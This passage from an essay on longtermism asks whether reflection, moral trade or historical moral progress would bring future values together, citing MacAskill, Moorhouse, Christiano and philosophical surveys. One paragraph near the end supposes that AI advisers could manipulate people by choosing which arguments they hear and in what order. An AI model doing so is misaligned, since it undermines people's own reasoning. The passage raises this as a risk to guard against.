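| Sympathy in our species | 300,000 | 23% |
| Mammals' care for their young | 200 million | 99.5% |

These figures assume that nothing is special about the present, which would be false if people were about to gain the power to redesign minds or make their values permanent. But the order of the rows is probably right, so dispositions that humans share with other mammals are more likely to survive than any moral opinion, even one that nearly everyone now holds. The ranking gives little reason to expect sympathy to outlast cruelty, or cruelty to outlast sympathy, since anger and the wish to retaliate may be as old as sympathy.

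## Whether reflection would bring values together

Sympathy and the wish to retaliate may both be very old, but people could act on them differently if they thought for longer. Several optimists rely on this possibility when they hope the future will follow the values people would hold after reflection rather than their current ones.

### Better conditions for thinking

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give four reasons why future agents who cared about moral reflection would be better at it than we are. They would probably be more intelligent and rational. They would know more of the facts that bear on moral questions, perhaps because machines let them experience something of what another being feels. Philosophy would have advanced, and they would have more time and resources for thinking. These are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes but weaker reasons to expect agreement, since, as Brauner and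 Grosse-Holz acknowledge, people's conclusions may depend on the moral intuitions they started with.

Christiano has a similar hope, which is partly why he guesses that a future shaped by everyone's long-term aims would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He also cares most about those of his values that depend least on accidents of history, so values he holds because he is human matter more to him than values he picked up in childhood. Since he shares the former with other humans, he would lose less if everyone had a say.

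Christiano would lose a factor of 10 in value if people who agreed with him controlled a tenth of all resources and everyone else spent theirs on things he thought worthless. Losing a factor of 1,000 would leave him with 0.1 per cent. MacAskill reached a similar figure in *What We Owe the Future*, where he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at under 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised this to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he and Moorhouse wrote for Forethought. Neither man's estimate is based on measurements, and they use different standards, since Christiano compares the future with one that follows his own values and MacAskill compares it with the best that could happen.

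### Why most people may not aim at the good

A woman who gives to a famine charity may simply want hungry people to eat, or she may want to do whatever is best and believe that giving to the charity is best. Only the second motive would lead her to switch if she learned that something else was better. Philosophers call the second motive wanting the good *de dicto*, meaning under the description "good". Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely, even under fairly good conditions, that most people with power would come to want the good in this sense and also reach the correct view of what it is.

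Present agreement is poor evidence that reflection would bring values together, because people have done so little reflecting. Two walkers who start from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart are separated by less than 2 metres after 10 metres, but by about 17 miles after 100 miles. Agreement on goods like health, which serve many different goals, may also end once people have far more power to design lives. Someone who values only pleasure might then aim for uniform bliss, in which a person has hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. After years of coercion by the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

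Very capable AI advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people would still choose what to ask them. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether those aims are wrong. Someone may buy his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that years of ethical reflection would persuade him to spend the money on strangers.

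Wealth might help more. A person's tenth house adds less to her comfort than her first, but the millionth person she helps gains as much as the first did. So as people grow richer, even a weak wish to do good could guide most of their spending. But some selfish wishes are also hard to satisfy, such as wanting twice as many copies of oneself or more galaxies than a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion they could earn from a 5 per cent return on their $16 trillion of wealth. This is weak evidence about people a billion times richer, but it doesn't suggest that people spend mostly on others once they are comfortable.

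The remaining argument depends on whether some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, as *moral realism* holds. If they are, the truth might seem alien to most people. They might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it for fear that it would move them to make sacrifices. If there are no such truths, each person can aim only at what they would want after reflection. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure mattered would converge only if they chose the same experiences from an enormous range, and Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect that. They therefore doubt the common belief that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or machines. They think shared human nature is too weak to lead people to one precise set of values, so either something would draw very different minds to the same values or there would be little convergence at all.

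This argument is convincing about near-perfect futures, but much less so about decent ones. Two people who never agree on which blissful experience is best may still agree that both are better than agony. Human nature might be enough to produce that agreement, and so to settle whether the future is better than nothing.

### Trade without agreement

People who disagree about what matters can still do each other favours. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this *moral trade*. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it the most likely route to a future that achieves most of what it could, provided that at least a small minority, perhaps holding as little as a millionth of all power, aims at the right things.

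Groups gain most from trade when they want different resources. Imagine 1,000 reachable galaxies, including our own. Homebodies hold 90 per cent of the power. Nine-tenths of what they care about is their share of our own galaxy, and the other tenth is their share of the rest. Expanders hold 10 per cent of the power and want to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people, no matter where. The two groups could divide every galaxy in proportion to their power, but both would do better if the Expanders gave up their claim to our galaxy in return for four-fifths of the others.

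| | Homebodies get | Expanders get |
|---|---|---|
| Every galaxy divided 90 to 10 | 90% of what they want | 10% of what they want |
| Homebodies take our galaxy and a fifth of the others | 92% | 80% |

Both groups gain without either changing its mind. But the Homebodies could have held out for much better terms, since the Expanders gain from any offer above about 10 per cent of the other galaxies. A minority's gains from trade therefore depend on its bargaining position as well as on how unusual its wishes are.

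If the Homebodies also wanted as many galaxies as possible, every galaxy one group gained would be lost to the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill think groups like these will usually gain little from trade unless one use of a resource serves both. Suppose half of the resources belong to people who value only bliss and half to people who value only wisdom. If each group uses its share separately, it gets 50 per cent of what it could get from all the resources. If they could pool their resources to create minds that were 80 per cent as blissful and 80 per cent as wise as possible, each would get 80 per cent. Similar values don't guarantee that such a shared use exists. Two groups devoted to worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

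Trade could also protect beings who can't bargain, if someone who can bargain cares about them. If treating artificial workers well cost 1 per cent of the world's output, a tenth of the population, earning average incomes, could pay for it with 10 per cent of their income. If it cost 0.1 per cent, they would need to give up only 1 per cent. Few such deals exist for farmed animals today, partly because organising and enforcing them is hard. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make contracts reliable and negotiation cheap, which would remove this obstacle. Trade would still fail if a few people held all the power and none of them cared about the beings in question, or if a majority banned what a minority valued most.

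### When a bargain becomes a threat

Paying an owner to treat his artificial workers well is a trade if he would have treated them badly even with no prospect of payment. But if he builds suffering minds so that somebody will pay him to stop, he is making a threat, and paying him encourages others to copy him.

Suppose the Expanders have their four-fifths of the galaxies, worth 80 points to them, and a faction that controls 1 per cent of all galaxies threatens to fill its share with misery. If a galaxy of misery is as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good, carrying out the threat would lower the Expanders' total by only 1 point. If it is 100 times as bad, their total would fall to −20, which they would consider worse than an empty universe. They would then do better to hand over everything they had than to let the faction carry out its threat. So a faction with 1 per cent of the resources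 could destroy most of the gains from trade without harming anyone.

The Expanders might protect themselves by becoming known for never giving in, since a threat that never works is not worth making. But the faction might not believe them and might carry out the threat to protect its own reputation. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so would lose resources to people who do. They aren't sure that a legal system that could prevent threats would be stable, or that everyone would agree to it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected threats to use few resources, which may be right, but the example shows that even a small amount could be enough to outweigh the good for anyone who thinks suffering counts for much more than happiness.

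### The spread of liberal values

There is some evidence on whether argument and experience already bring people's values together, but it is hard to interpret. People may agree because they have discovered a moral truth, because their shared psychology makes the same arguments persuasive to them, or because they live under similar conditions that favour similar views.

The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), argues that the simplest explanation for most of the world's move towards liberalism over the centuries is that liberalism is correct and people are slowly finding this out. He defines liberalism as treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing needless violence and coercion. Countries ended slavery and judicial torture, gave women the vote, dismantled empires and adopted democracy. No country was a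 democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Huemer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if separate causes had pushed so many countries the same way on so many issues.

In Huemer's account, a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some error in their society's morals. They tend to argue well and hold influential positions, so others gradually follow. The next reformers start from there, so no one has to see the whole truth. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted tolerating other religions, they could more easily see that atheists deserved toleration too.

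Hopster (2019) answers in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that moral changes in different societies were never independent. Societies that trade, share technology and have been through the same world wars influence one another, and people who accept equality in one area come under pressure to be consistent in others. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson instead attributes the trend to wealth, which he thinks leads people to return to forager values. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people today would approve of the changes whatever their direction, because the changes shaped the values they judge by.

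Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, gives the best explanation of why the changes fit together. Most people in an oppressive society don't want others to abuse them, and they resist when they can. He thinks hunter-gatherers overthrew their domineering leaders for this reason, that farming brought hierarchy back, and that the liberal trend is partly a second revolt. As societies become safer, people also find it easier to feel for others. Neither process requires anyone to perceive a moral truth. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, claims that this explanation has a gap. One possible reply is that if morality consists of rules that self-interested people could all rationally accept, self-interest might lead to moral truth.

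These explanations make different predictions about beings who cannot resist. Concern should eventually reach animals and artificial minds if people are discovering that suffering matters, but it may not if liberal values spread because the oppressed demanded better treatment. Cofnas notes that concern for animal welfare has grown in much of the world, which self-interest doesn't explain, but factory farming has grown as well. The history of liberalism therefore seems better evidence for common social conditions than for moral truth. Agreement between minds that shared no ancestry or culture would be much stronger evidence for moral truth, but we don't know of any such minds.

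### Which arguments change opinion

Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2019) studied 44 years of American polling on 74 issues. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, they found that opinions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness tended to gain ground, and that those with a greater advantage gained it faster. Support for same-sex marriage grew quickly because the case for it appeals to fairness, while the case against it appeals mainly to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia and pornography moved more slowly because both sides have strong arguments.

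The explanation is that nearly everyone considers harm and fairness relevant to morality, while arguments from authority, loyalty or purity persuade mainly conservatives. A simplified version shows what this implies. If 2 per cent of opponents come to support a policy each year and 1 per cent of supporters turn against it, support settles at

2 / (2 + 1) = 67 per cent

If only 0.5 per cent of supporters turn against it, support settles at 80 per cent. If the two rates are equal, support settles at 50 per cent. More discussion would speed up the switching but would not produce agreement unless almost all the switching went one way.

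These results are good evidence of a shared psychology. They don't show that the winning opinions are true, because the same process wouldn't help a true opinion spread if it had no obvious link to harm or fairness. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 issues and 94 societies, and added liberty to harm and fairness. A good fit across such different societies would make a purely American explanation unlikely, but people might still be responding alike to the same kinds of argument rather than finding the truth. A psychology that favours arguments about harm is encouraging for the far future, but it would protect powerless beings only if people recognised that those beings could suffer and changed their behaviour as well as their survey answers.

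### Philosophers who have already reflected

Professional philosophers have spent more time than most people reflecting on morality, and they still disagree. In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), David Bourget and David Chalmers report the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers who work or publish in English. About 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 per cent towards deontology, which starts from duties, and 31 per cent towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one. If only one of these theories is right, most of the philosophers were mistaken after years of careful thought. About 45 per cent also said that it is wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 48 per cent said that it isn't.

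They agreed much more on other questions. About 82 per cent thought abortion permissible in the case they considered, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. Better reasoning might explain this, but academics also share an education and a political culture, which are at least as good an explanation. About 62 per cent favoured moral realism, which shows that believing in a moral truth does not lead people to agree on what it is.

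The survey is a limited test of whether reflection brings values together, because philosophers' careers last only a few decades and they work mostly on unsettled questions. Beings who thought for a million years, with better evidence about consciousness, might resolve many of these questions. But the survey counts against the idea that intelligence and goodwill produce agreement quickly.

### What reflection would need

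For reflection to bring values together, powerful people must first want to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would find the idea senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or regard their wiser selves as undesirably alien. Arguments that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection may not persuade them in an afternoon, just as it would have been hard to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest. People would therefore have to decide in advance to trust conclusions they couldn't yet follow.

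Reflection also takes time, which people would lose if some group locked in its values first. A temporary agreement not to make irreversible decisions would help, but everyone able to make such decisions would have to keep it.

People would need protection from manipulation too. Strimling writes in Nautilus that good arguments change public opinion only if people openly discuss the question, and a ruler could prevent that. AI advisers could manipulate people more subtly by choosing which arguments they heard and in what order. Ten minutes of one lecture shifted people's agreement with longtermism, so an adviser that someone consulted every day for years could presumably shift that person's views far more. The person might still believe he had reached those views through his own reflection.

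Finally, people must be willing to act on what they conclude. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the hope that later generations could call off space settlement if they found it would do more harm than good. Those generations would need better judgement and values than ours, enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to leave, and the will to resist strong economic incentives. In a model of a future whose value probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, this option added only 0.07. It added so little because agents good enough to give up settlement on moral grounds would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, while indifferent or cruel agents would never use the option.
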